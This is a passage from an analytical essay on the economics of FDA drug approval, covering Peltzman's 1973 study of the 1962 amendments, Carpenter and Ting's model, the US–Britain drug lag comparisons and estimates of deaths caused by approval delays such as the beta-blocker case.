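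Congress could instead ask the FDA for advice and make each decision itself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that a principal does better to delegate the decision, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto is also usually worse for the principal than delegating fully, except when the conflict is extreme. This favors Congress's practice of writing the standard and leaving individual drugs to the agency, since legislators are very uncertain about any particular drug.

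Some bias may be useful, as in Prendergast's account of officials who search harder because they distrust companies. In Bubb and Warren (2012), *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, a president appoints the head of an agency that looks for problems to regulate. Someone who cares more than the president about clean air will search harder for pollutants, but will then write stricter rules than the president wants. The president does best to accept some of that strictness to get the extra effort. But if the appointee values the benefits of regulation twice as much as the president does, the resulting rules are worth nothing to the president in their model.

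Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) find in *Optimally Biased Expertise* that a principal who already leans towards one decision should choose an agent who leans the same way but less strongly, since that agent will gather more information before deciding. A Congress inclined to refuse doubtful drugs would then want officials slightly less inclined to refuse them. The theory therefore gives a reason for officials to differ somewhat from Congress, but it doesn't settle whether they should be more cautious or less.

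### Bias or high stakes

Suppose the FDA approves a drug only when it is at least 80% likely to be good. A delegate with k = 4 would set that threshold if the two mistakes were equally bad, and so would an unbiased delegate if a mistaken approval were four times as bad as a mistaken refusal. The threshold depends on k and a only through their product, so an outsider cannot separate them by observing the threshold.

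The two cases call for opposite judgments. If a is really 4, approving the middle group of 30 drugs would gain 21 from the good ones and lose 36 from the nine bad ones, a net loss of 15. Refusing them is therefore correct, and an official who approved them to seem less timid would do harm. Refusal would still keep 21 good drugs off the market, but any deaths for lack of them would not be evidence of bias. Strictness would be even weaker evidence of bias for products that could do harm on a larger scale than drugs, as some people fear AI models could.

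Critics often overlook this difficulty. *Drug Evaluations*, an article on the two kinds of error, calls American drug testing biased because it puts enormous stress on avoiding mistaken approvals and largely ignores mistaken refusals. Ignoring mistaken refusals altogether would certainly be a bias, but an agency could give mistaken approvals much more weight without being biased. Judging whether it is biased requires estimates of a and b that do not come from the agency's own behavior.

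Those estimates are partly judgments of value. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* points out that regulators who are supposed to make such trade-offs for the public would need to know what the public prefers. It is also unclear how the FDA weighs the two mistakes. Even Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that its balance between safety and efficacy "is not readily observable".

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, found ten studies that mainly measured how quickly the FDA acted and only a handful that measured whether it approved or refused drugs. The agency's speed doesn't show whether its threshold for approval is right.

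An agency with k equal to 1 can also be too strict if it treats reversible decisions as final. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give the example of a patient who needs treatment in two periods. One treatment is known to work half the time. The other is new, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so it also has a 50% chance of working at first. If the patient tries the new treatment and it works, the chance that it will work again rises to two-thirds. If it fails, the patient can switch to the known one. Starting with the new treatment gives about 1.08 healthy periods on average, compared with 1 for using the known treatment both times.

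By this argument, the FDA should accept a somewhat lower p for a poorly understood drug than the formula gives, as long as doctors will learn from using it and the agency will withdraw it if it fails. Viscusi and Zeckhauser believe the FDA does the opposite and avoids uncertain drugs, though they acknowledge that its conservatism in assessing drug risks is not well documented. The argument is weaker for drugs whose harm takes years to appear, or that patients take without anyone recording the results.

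### Companies decide what the FDA sees

So far the set of 100 drugs has been fixed, but companies choose which drugs to test and submit. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of them to the FDA, about one in six, and had abandoned the rest or left them unresolved. The agency's mistakes depend on which drugs companies submit, and companies decide that partly by guessing what the agency will approve.

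In Carpenter and Ting's model, neither side knows a drug's true quality, but the company starts with a better guess. It can run up to two trials, whose results everyone sees. After each one, it can apply for approval or give up. Trials and applications cost money. The regulator insists on higher quality than the company does, because a mediocre drug can still be profitable.

A drug that looked promising from the start needs one successful trial to satisfy the regulator, and a weaker one needs two, but only the company knows which kind it has. After one success, a company with a weak drug may therefore apply at once and hope the regulator takes it for a promising one. The regulator cannot tell the two apart, so unless most drugs are promising, it approves only some of the applications with one success, few enough that a company with a weak drug gains nothing by applying early.

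A small company with a weak drug is especially tempted to apply for approval after one successful trial instead of running a second, because trials cost it relatively more. The regulator knows this, so it refuses more early applications from small companies. It trusts large companies more and therefore approves more of their bad drugs.

A small company that pays for a second trial after the first fails probably has good reason to believe in its drug. If the second trial succeeds, the regulator is more willing to approve the drug, and it lets more bad drugs through as a result. A large company can easily afford to try again, so its persistence is little evidence that the drug works. This is why the pattern reverses when testing is long.

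Carpenter and Ting tested this on two sets of approved drugs. For 196 drugs from 1976 to 1985, they used a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, and counted the lines describing serious changes to each drug's label after approval. Half the drugs had such changes. For 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards, they checked whether each had been taken off the market in at least one other highly developed country, and whether it had never entered five or more such countries. The first was true of 6.1% of the drugs and the second of 2.9%. They measured a company's size by how many drugs it had already taken into human trials.

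The less intuitive prediction had the strongest support. Among larger companies' drugs that had spent a long time in trials, greater company size was associated with fewer signs of a mistaken approval in both sets. In the later set, a one-standard-deviation increase in size was associated with a drop of 9 percentage points in withdrawals abroad. Among drugs tested for a short time, the expected rise in mistakes with company size was statistically clear only in a group of 18 drugs.

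The model also implies that when applying becomes less burdensome, an application is weaker evidence of a drug's quality, so the regulator becomes more wary and mistakenly approves fewer drugs. Carpenter and Ting found some support for this after the 1992 user-fee law, which they think reduced the overall burden of applying by shortening the wait. They warn that better methods of detecting hazards could also explain the change.

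Their measures are indirect, because a company may keep a drug out of a country for commercial reasons, and a drug's side effects are more likely to come to light if it is widely used. They did not test the predictions about mistaken refusals, because most drugs approved abroad eventually win American approval and nobody can identify a good drug that every country refused. They also define a mistake by the regulator's own standard, so their results cannot show whether that standard is too high.

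Potential profit also affects who applies for approval. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing its trials by luck, a company can expect to profit from testing it whenever approval would bring in more than 20 times the cost of the trials. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that a regulator who ignores this motive could be overrun with poor products. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) argues that high potential profits attract doubtful drugs, which raises the rate of mistaken approvals.

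A strict standard discourages such gambles, but it can also discourage companies from submitting good drugs. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a company that knows how well its drug works and decides whether to run a trial and how many patients to enrol. As the regulator tightens the standard, companies with the weakest drugs drop out first. Eventually, only drugs better than existing treatments are worth submitting. Beyond that point, a stricter standard prevents no mistaken approvals, because nobody is submitting bad drugs, but it does stop companies from submitting good ones. Hossain and colleagues count these good drugs as mistaken refusals, although the regulator never sees them.

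One estimate, based on rough public figures for costs and revenues, is that the FDA's usual standard, which gives a useless drug at most a 5% chance of passing a trial, is about right for cancer and heart drugs with typical revenue. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion over its lifetime, a limit between 10% and 20% would be about right, so the usual standard may deter effective drugs with small markets. These estimates depend on companies knowing how good their drugs are before testing them, which is hard to believe given the high failure rate in trials.

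In the model, the FDA's record of refusals is also a poor guide to its strictness. When the agency relaxes its standard, companies begin to submit drugs that are only slightly better than existing treatments. These drugs often fail their trials, so the agency can refuse a larger share of the good drugs submitted even as the total number of good drugs kept from patients falls.

These responses would change the results for the 100 drugs. Approving everything gained 26 if companies would submit the same drugs without a review. If ending the review led them to sell 30 more drugs, each with a 20% chance of being good, the gain would fall to 8. Under the k = 4 delegate, companies that could foresee the decisions would submit only the 40 strongest drugs. The FDA would then approve every application it received, and its records would not include the 27 good drugs it would have refused.

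## The fall in new drugs after the 1962 law

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the losses that the FDA's records leave out. He estimated how many new drugs would have reached the market if Congress had not passed the 1962 amendments, compared that with the number that did, and put a dollar value on the difference. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a web page by critics of the agency, calls his work the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. Mulligan (2022) credits it with influencing academics and policy makers.

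### Peltzman's forecast

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody has marketed before. These drugs include almost all the important advances. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States in 1951–62 and 16.1 a year in 1963–70. The number of other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, fell more steeply, from about 298 a year to 94.

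The number might have fallen without the law, so Peltzman needed a forecast of what companies would otherwise have done. In his model, companies want more drugs on the market when they expect to sell more medicine, and they judge future sales from recent ones. Each year they launch enough new drugs to close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they already have. This gives

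n = a + bX + cP − kN,

where n is the number of new chemical entities in a year and N is the number that companies had already launched since 1945. X measures how many prescriptions pharmacies were filling about two years earlier, and P measures spending on doctors' services at that time, both as logarithms. The two-year gap allows for the time it then took to develop a drug.

Peltzman fitted the four constants, a, b, c and k, to the years 1948–62. He estimated k at 0.67, meaning that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The model accounted for 80% of the variation in launches. He then entered the figures for prescriptions and spending after 1962. The model predicted an average of 41 new chemical entities a year, almost exactly the earlier rate, but companies launched 25 fewer a year. Peltzman concluded that the law caused the whole fall.

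Fifteen yearly figures are a thin basis for estimating four constants and then forecasting eight years ahead. Peltzman did get a similar answer from different data. He compared 42 groups of drugs in 1960–62 to see how launches varied with the size and growth of each market. From this he predicted that launches in 1963–70 would run at 106% of the 1960–62 rate, but they ran at 43%. This second model adds only limited support because it explained just 14% of the variation between groups.

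The timing of the fall also raises doubts about Peltzman's conclusion, because launches had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the law. He replied that his model tracks this drop closely and predicts a recovery that never came. That reply depends on how reliable the model is. If 27 a year is taken as the new normal, the shortfall is about 11 a year instead of 25.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas raise a more basic objection in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Peltzman's variables describe the demand for drugs and leave out how hard or expensive it was to discover them. If anything besides the law made discovery harder after 1962, Peltzman would have blamed the law for that part of the shortfall.

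### What the missing drugs were worth

Even if the law caused the whole fall, patients might have been better off. If the missing drugs were the overpromoted ones that had worried Senator Kefauver, the law would have saved people money.

To find out, Peltzman used consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price. A patient who would pay $10 for a prescription costing $6 gains a surplus of $4. If the drug turns out to be worth only $2, the patient has wasted $4.

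Peltzman could not observe what drugs were worth to people, so he inferred it from sales. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand would have dropped as doctors learned from using the drugs. He compared sales one year and four years after launch. New chemical entities from 1960–62 had 8.3% of the prescriptions in their categories after one year and still had 8.3% after four. Their prices fell from 41% above those of older drugs to 33% above. For drugs launched in 1964–66, after the law, the share fell from 4.9% to 3.8%.

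After adjusting for price, demand for the earlier drugs had fallen slightly more, and Peltzman attributed the difference to early overoptimism that the law had since prevented. Even so, he estimated that a year's new drugs before the law produced only $0.4 million of waste in their first year on the market, compared with a surplus of about $43 million. After the law, fewer drugs were launched each year, and they produced a first-year surplus of about $10 million.

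Because people use a drug for years, Peltzman also counted the later benefits, discounting them by 10% a year. A typical year's new drugs were worth $491 million before the law and $82 million after it, a loss of roughly $400 million, or $330 million if a drug remains useful for only 15 years. That loss is the lifetime value of the drugs missing from a single year, and he thought the country lost that much again every year.

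Part of this large difference comes from how he calculated surplus. He assumed that demand follows a straight line with the same slope before and after the law, which makes surplus proportional to the square of the quantity sold. When new drugs' typical share of their markets fell from 12.6% to 5.5%, the estimated surplus therefore fell by about four-fifths.

The slope of the demand curve was very uncertain. One way of fitting the data implied that a 10% rise in price would reduce a new drug's market share by about 7%, and another implied an effect ten times as large. Peltzman used the midpoint between the two slopes, which gave a loss of $420 million before any allowance for waste. With his formula and data, the first slope would give about $2.6 billion and the second about $230 million. His dollar figures are therefore rough, as he warned, but even $230 million is a substantial loss.

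### Checking the market against the experts

This method relies on the judgment of ordinary doctors, so Peltzman also looked at purchases by hospitals, which were better informed and often had committees to choose their medicines. At first hospitals bought much less of the pre-1962 drugs. One year after launch, these drugs had 5.6% of sales in their categories in hospitals and 14% elsewhere. But hospitals came to agree with ordinary doctors, and after four years the shares were 11.8% in hospitals and 13.6% elsewhere.

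He also looked at which drugs California and Illinois paid for under their public assistance programs. If the FDA had begun screening out useless drugs in 1962, newer drugs should have been more likely to appear on the states' lists. In Illinois, a drug's age made no clear difference. California's list included 43% of the older drugs but only 29% of the newer ones.

The American Medical Association's evaluations gave the law more support. Peltzman classed a drug as doubtful if the association questioned whether it worked or thought a cheaper or better alternative existed. By this test, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and Peltzman did not think it was enough to show that the law had reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs. He suggested that an arbitrary quota on new drugs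 would have had much the same effect as the FDA's review.

The association's figures do not fully support that conclusion, because the share of doubtful drugs had halved. But if the same proportions held for drugs the association did not evaluate, companies launched about 30 sound drugs and 7 doubtful ones a year just before the law, and about 15 sound and fewer than 2 doubtful ones afterwards. If the law caused all of this change, it kept out two or three sound drugs for every doubtful one.

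Peltzman used the same evaluations to make a more generous estimate of the waste the law prevented. He assumed that all spending on drugs of unproven efficacy was wasted, even if the association recommended them for some conditions. This put the saving at $100–150 million a year. He thought this estimate should be reduced by more than half, because sales of the doubtful drugs shrank as doctors gained experience with them.

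He weighed this saving against the $300–400 million lost because there were fewer new drugs, and another $50 million lost because existing drugs faced less competition and so cost slightly more. Americans were spending about $5 billion a year on drugs. He concluded that the law was comparable, for consumers, to a 5–10 percent tax on those purchases.

Peltzman leaves drug safety out of this calculation, although Congress acted because of thalidomide. This makes the comparison lopsided, because the shortfall in new drugs reflects everything the law required, including animal tests and supervised trials, while the only benefit he counts is money saved on drugs that did not work.

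Peltzman dealt with safety in a longer study, where he compared the harm from an occasional drug disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. Seidman describes this comparison as highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters or breakthroughs to expect. Peltzman thought it safest to conclude that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance. He still thought the public would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

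### Can doctors tell whether a drug works?

Peltzman's estimate of waste relies on the assumption that doctors find out within four years whether a drug is any good. Seidman questions this because doctors see too few patients to learn much without a large controlled experiment, cannot keep up with the medical literature, rely heavily on what manufacturers say, and do not pay for the drugs themselves. If doctors cannot detect a useless drug, they will keep prescribing it, and its steady sales will look like proof of its value.

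*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process* (2016), a conference paper subtitled as a reply to Peltzman, takes this objection further. It argues that only good trials can reveal what a drug does, but they cost more than bad ones. Without a referee to insist on quality, companies that run cheap, poor trials will drive out those that run good ones. This would also help explain why a law that seemed to harm consumers, and did not clearly enrich drug companies, remained so popular, a puzzle Peltzman raises at the end of his article.

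There is some evidence that doctors did learn. The market share of the 16 doubtful drugs from 1960–62 fell by an average of 12.9% a year between their first and fourth years. But at that rate a drug would still have about two-thirds of its original share in its fourth year, so doctors learned slowly. The sample of 16 drugs is also small.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, where the article had also appeared, and Peltzman replied. People have asked ever since how many of the missing drugs doctors and patients would eventually have found ineffective, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute in its summary of Mulligan's recent *Peltzman Revisited*. *Peltzman Revisited* applies cost-benefit analysis to generic drugs and COVID-19 vaccines and gives no new estimate for the 1960s.

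FDA officials argued that the missing drugs had not mattered, because the number of "truly important, significant, and unique" new medicines had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a significant change. Grabowski and colleagues add that most academic lists of important drugs show a decline, as does at least one earlier FDA ranking.

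New drugs' share of sales fell about as steeply as their number. New chemical entities launched in 1957–61 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those launched in 1967–71 made up 5.5% at the end of theirs. If companies had given up only trivial products, sales should have held up better. But sales are an imperfect guide to medical importance, because a drug that saves the lives of people with a rare disease may never sell well.

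### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from other explanations for the decline. Companies might already have made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Better science might have led them to run more expensive safety tests even without the law. Thalidomide might have frightened companies and doctors away from new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that this fear would have reduced the number of drugs under investigation even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

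An earlier study by the economist Martin Baily had tried to account for the exhaustion of easy discoveries, using the number of drugs launched in previous years to measure it. Baily found that both exhaustion and regulation contributed to the fall in new drugs. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of exhaustion almost disappeared, which suggested that Baily's measure was unreliable.

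Researchers compared the American drug industry with Britain's. British companies had access to the same science and had been more directly affected by thalidomide, but they faced looser rules. From 1963 a British committee reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, much as the FDA had done since 1938, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. If the American industry declined faster than the British one in the 1960s, the 1962 law was a likely reason.

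The researchers compared the number of new chemical entities that each country's laboratories discovered and brought to market there with what the industry had spent on research about five years earlier. Turned round to show spending per drug, their figures are as follows:

| Period | United States, millions of 1963 dollars per drug | Britain, millions of 1963 dollars per drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
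| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost of a new drug rose about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something other than American law was therefore making drugs more expensive to discover, but another factor made the American increase about twice as large.

For a more careful estimate, the researchers assumed that without the law, the number of drugs per research dollar would have fallen at the British rate, about 15% a year. They measured how much further it had fallen in the United States from 1962, and estimated that the law had raised the cost of a drug 2.3-fold. When they instead measured strictness by the FDA's average approval time, which had risen from 7 months before the law to 27 months by 1967, the increase was about 1.9-fold. Allowing for longer development times reduced the estimates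 slightly, so their final range was 1.8 to 2.3. They estimated that regulation accounted for more than a third of the total rise in costs.

The comparison with Britain was designed to understate the effect of regulation. Many British companies also had to meet American requirements because they hoped to sell in the United States, and Britain tightened its own rules somewhat in 1963. Both would have raised British costs, yet the method treats the whole British increase as unrelated to regulation.

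The comparison could also overstate the law's effect. The British figures start in 1960, so we can't check whether the two industries had followed the same trend before the law. If American companies had used up their easy discoveries sooner, the comparison would wrongly attribute the resulting decline to the law. But later British experience supports the researchers' interpretation. After Britain began to require proof of efficacy in 1971, its cost per drug more than doubled, while the American cost rose by about a third.

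These estimates concern the cost of a drug, and Peltzman's concern the number of drugs, so the two are not directly comparable. If the law left total research spending unchanged, companies that launched 16 drugs a year would have launched roughly 29 to 37 without it. The shortfall would be 13 to 21 drugs a year, or between half and five-sixths of Peltzman's 25. It would be larger if cheaper research would also have led companies to spend more on it.

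The British comparison is the better evidence of the law's effect because it allows for changes that affected both countries. It supports Peltzman's view that the law substantially reduced the supply of new drugs, but not his view that the law explains the whole decline. It does not show whether patients would have been better off with the missing drugs.

Smaller companies seem to have suffered most. Grabowski and Vernon report in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) that 51 companies launched at least one new chemical entity in 1957–61, but only 23 did in 1967–71. The four largest companies' share of new-drug sales rose from 24% to 49%, though their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%. Large companies could better afford the higher costs, and many could also test and sell a drug abroad while the FDA was still considering it. Some drugs missing from the American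 count were therefore on sale in other countries.

### How Congress and the FDA responded

Milton Friedman brought Peltzman's findings to the public in a 1973 *Newsweek* column. According to *Trends*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Friedman argued that the 1962 rules harmed consumers far more than they could help them, and that perhaps the FDA should not exist.

Senator Gaylord Nelson, whose subcommittee had long been interested in the drug industry, held five days of hearings in February and March of that year. Seidman reports that the subcommittee's staff saw the hearings as a chance to refute the critics and considered Peltzman's findings worthless and "dangerous". Nelson invited Peltzman and Friedman to document their charges or withdraw them.

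The FDA's officials, who testified first, pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 but did not discuss Peltzman's explanation for it. They also said that Americans were not going without any important drug "whose safety and effectiveness have been adequately substantiated". Seidman observes that this was close to a tautology, because the FDA decided what counted as adequate. One official objected that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. The agency nevertheless told the subcommittee that the benefits of its system far outweighed the risks, without trying to measure either.

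When Peltzman testified, Nelson repeatedly demanded that he name one significant drug available in Britain but not in the United States. Without one, Nelson said, "your whole case just collapses". Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate also covered drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody could name. He did mention two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. The FDA and Nelson thought a similar drug already on sale in the United States was a good enough alternative, although it was unsafe for some patients with asthma or heart failure. Doctors in Britain later discovered further side effects from the two drugs.

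Nelson had a stronger argument when he questioned whether sales showed a drug's worth. He cited a medicine that doctors prescribed often but most experts thought they should hardly use. A congressional aide made the point more bluntly to Seidman, calling a new drug "another killer drug in the hands of doctors who will misuse it". But if the problem is careless prescribing, refusing new drugs is an odd remedy, since doctors can misuse old ones just as easily.

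Peltzman remembered the occasion more cheerfully. "I had a lot of fun, given the odds," he said in a sympathetic profile, Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). According to the profile, the 1975 Economic Report to Congress cited his numbers in calling for an overhaul of drug regulation, so his work did have some influence in Washington.

FDA officials were more receptive to William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared the individual drugs available in Britain and the United States. One senior official told Seidman that economic analysis was "kind of ridiculous" but called Wardell's work important. Wardell discussed each drug's safety and effectiveness, which the FDA's own reviewers assessed every day.

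In 1974 Richard Crout, who directed the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing. He told senators that some drugs available only abroad might be more effective, safer or more convenient, and that any delay in getting important drugs was an inevitable result of the law's standards. He did not think Congress should repeal those standards.

By then the agency had changed some of its staff. It had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several employees blamed one official, who distrusted anything a drug company said and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. In 1970, managers began to remove such bottlenecks and moved some of the more sceptical reviewers to other jobs. Associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader saw this as a surrender to the industry, and two congressional inquiries took up the reviewers'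 complaints.

A government investigation reported in April 1977 that FDA managers had purged reviewers who were adversarial toward companies, sometimes illegally. It did not find that the industry controlled the agency. The managers had sincerely believed that the reviewers were too hostile and that the FDA should approve drugs more readily. The report did not say whether they were right. An economist on the review panel's staff had concluded that the available evidence did not allow a firm judgment on whether the 1962 law had left consumers better or worse off.

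## What the late arrival of medicines cost patients

William Wardell could list the drugs that Americans were missing, which Peltzman could not do for Senator Nelson. Wardell's lists are good evidence of what American patients went without, but estimates of how many died as a result are much less reliable.

### Drugs that Britain had and the United States lacked

Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, counted both the drugs that reached the United States late and those that arrived early from 1962 to 1971. Earlier accounts of the drug lag had listed only the late ones. Wardell and Lasagna's update, in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), covers 180 new drugs in nine areas of medicine.

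By the end of 1971, 82 of these drugs were on sale in both countries. Wardell recorded which country had each one first and by how many years. The other 98 were on sale in only one country, and he counted how long each had been available there. Adding up the years for all the drugs gives a total in "drug-years".

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drugs that went on sale there first | 43 | 25 |
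| Average lead | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Total lead | 120 drug-years | 59 drug-years |
| Drugs on sale only there | 77 | 21 |
| Average time on sale by the end of 1971 | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Total time on sale | 256 drug-years | 68 drug-years |

The remaining 14 shared drugs went on sale in both countries in the same year.

A count like this gives a breakthrough and a minor variant the same weight, so Wardell also read the trials of the missing drugs and asked doctors about them. Specialists at British teaching hospitals thought back to the last ten patients they had treated with a drug and predicted what would have happened without it. They expected that without two newer asthma drugs, salbutamol and orciprenaline, only a third of their patients would be unaffected and 19% would have a worse outlook. In Rochester, New York, only six of 45 specialists in relevant fields had heard of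 salbutamol. Wardell warned that the British answers were subjective, and they came from doctors who had chosen these drugs, but nobody had better data.

The gap was widest for heart, lung and stomach drugs and for diuretics. Each country had about the same number of cancer drugs that the other lacked, and none of these drugs stood out as especially good or bad.

Wardell and Lasagna found little evidence that lax regulation in Britain had injured many people. They identified only three products that the United States had avoided and Britain later withdrew or restricted as toxic, and they judged the damage small. They also cite a North American hospital study in which only two of 27 deaths from drug reactions involved new drugs. This study is weaker evidence than it seems, because North American regulators had already screened the new drugs those patients took.

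Wardell and Lasagna concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution, and their evidence supports that, at least for heart and lung drugs. The strongest evidence against their view is an epidemic of asthma deaths in Britain in the 1960s, mostly among the young. Doctors linked it to overuse of inhalers, and one theory blamed a highly concentrated version of an old drug, isoproterenol. Its maker never applied to sell that version in the United States. Wardell and Lasagna blamed poor monitoring of drugs already on sale. Trials before approval would probably have missed the danger, because it came from patients using an inhaler too often.

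They were less convincing when they estimated how many deaths a missing drug had caused. For about five years Britain had a safer type of sleeping pill that the FDA had not approved for that use. They estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills in a period that long. The safer pills made up a third of prescriptions in New Zealand, where officials had encouraged doctors to switch, and from this they reasoned that a third of the American deaths were preventable. This assumes that American doctors would have switched as readily and that the patients most likely to take an overdose would have switched as often as everyone else.

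### Beta-blockers

The best-known case in the dispute involves beta-blockers, which slow the heart by blocking some effects of adrenaline. One of them, propranolol, went on sale in Britain in 1965 and in the United States in 1968. The FDA at first approved it only for certain irregular heartbeats and two less common conditions. In 1973 the agency also approved it for angina, chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart. By 1975 the agency had still not approved it for high blood pressure, about ten years after studies first showed that it lowered blood pressure.

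Econlib, an economics website, overstates the absence of beta-blockers when it says they were not available in the United States until 1976. Once the beta-blocker propranolol was on sale, American doctors could legally prescribe it for any condition, and a 1971 American Medical Association handbook recommended it for angina. But the manufacturer could not give instructions for an unapproved use, and a doctor who prescribed the drug for one was in a weaker position if the patient sued.

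Americans had no other beta-blocker. Large trials of the newer ones stopped for a time on suspicion that the drugs caused tumours in one strain of mouse, and the FDA ordered long-term animal studies. Scientists abroad did not fully accept the evidence. Wardell and Lasagna pointed out that doctors already used several drugs that cause tumours in animals, including oestrogens and a standard treatment for tuberculosis. Still, patients may take a beta-blocker for decades, so the possibility of cancer was worth checking.

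One of the newer drugs, practolol, did have harmful side effects, which were discovered in Britain only after 250,000 patient-years of use. About 1,000 people claimed compensation, 100 of them for severe injuries. The FDA's defenders cited practolol as an example of harm that the lag had prevented. Wardell, in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979), replied that the drug's benefits would far outweigh this harm, because it would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it "optimally" after heart attacks. But doctors seldom use any drug optimally, and practolol's maker had never asked the FDA to approve it.

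In November 1981 the FDA approved another beta-blocker, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Gieringer applied that rate to the seven months between the main trial's publication and the approval, and got about 4,000 to 5,800 avoidable deaths. He noted that some clinical evidence for this use of beta-blockers had existed since 1974, so he also calculated the toll over seven years. This gave 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, several times the toll of thalidomide and the other major drug disasters.

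More than nine-tenths of that larger figure comes from the years before the timolol trial had reported, so it mostly reflects the wait for strong proof, and a faster review would have prevented very few of the deaths. Both figures assume that every suitable patient would have taken the drug from the first day. According to UCSF's *Wider use beta blockers after heart attacks could save thousands lives* (2000), doctors were still prescribing beta-blockers to too few heart attack patients nearly twenty years after the approval. If only a quarter of suitable patients had taken them between 1974 and 1981, the estimated death toll would fall to between 11,000 and 18,000. Gieringer concedes in a footnote that doctors could have prescribed propranolol in the meantime, though few liked to use a drug for an unapproved purpose.

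### How to count deaths from delay

The reasoning behind such estimates is simple. If a drug will start saving lives tomorrow, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* argues, then people must have died for lack of it while the FDA was making up its mind. The number of deaths is

D × e × u × t,

where D is the number of people who die of the disease each year, e the share of those deaths that the drug prevents in people who take it, u the share of patients who would take it, and t the delay in years. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and half the patients would take a drug that prevents a tenth of deaths, each year of delay costs 5,000 lives.

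The timolol figures show what happens when u is set at 1. It is just as easy to exaggerate the drug's effect, e, because a benefit that looks likely may not be real. Wardell and Lasagna counted Britain's four-year lead with the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate as a distinct advantage, provided that the drug prevented heart disease. By the time their book appeared, a large American trial had found no such benefit in people who had already had a heart attack. Gieringer suggested that vitamin and mineral supplements might prevent 3,500 cancer deaths a year if the FDA let their makers advertise the possibility. In the 1990s, two large trials found more lung cancer among smokers who took beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A.

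Choosing only successful drugs inflates the total in another way. Sun and Philipson (2010), in *Cost of Caution*, estimate that getting modern HIV treatment a year earlier would have been worth $19 billion to patients, and getting the breast cancer drug Herceptin a year earlier $8 billion. They acknowledge that they picked success stories. But a regulator deciding whether to shorten the last phase of trials does not yet know which drugs will succeed. Many drugs that enter that phase fail, and releasing all of them a year early would have exposed patients to the failures too.

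Gieringer's broader estimate avoids some of these problems because it starts from deaths that were actually prevented. With help from medical experts, he judged that new drugs had lowered the American death rate by 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. In a population of about 200 million, that means these drugs were preventing 100,000 to 204,000 deaths a year by 1977. The number of lives saved annually had grown by an average of 3,700 to 7,600 each year over those 27 years. If every drug had arrived a year later, each year's total would have been lower by that amount, a loss of 37,000 to 76,000 lives a decade.

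He then multiplied by the FDA's review times for important drugs, which after recent reforms he put at 8 to 19 months. This gave an estimate of 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade. The lowest figure leaves out tuberculosis, whose main drugs predated 1950.

More than 70% of the benefit came from treating high blood pressure and preventing the strokes it causes. Yet by Gieringer's account, doctors neglected these drugs for over a decade after the first approvals, until a public campaign in the early 1970s. Only 12% of people with high blood pressure had it under control in 1960–62, compared with 45% or more after the campaign. Approving the drugs a year later would hardly have delayed the campaign by a year. Excluding high blood pressure and stroke lowers his estimate to about 8,000 to 22,000 lives lost per decade for each year of delay. That is too low, since some of these patients did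 benefit before the campaign.

On the other side, Gieringer listed the drug disasters since 1950 that had caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. The three largest by far were thalidomide, the British inhalers, and clioquinol, a diarrhoea remedy that crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan. He estimated that if the United States had suffered at the same rate as other developed countries, it would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 disabling injuries over the thirty years. He rounded this up generously, to 5,000 casualties a decade or 10,000 at worst. He also credited the FDA with avoiding all three disasters, though it had refused only thalidomide.

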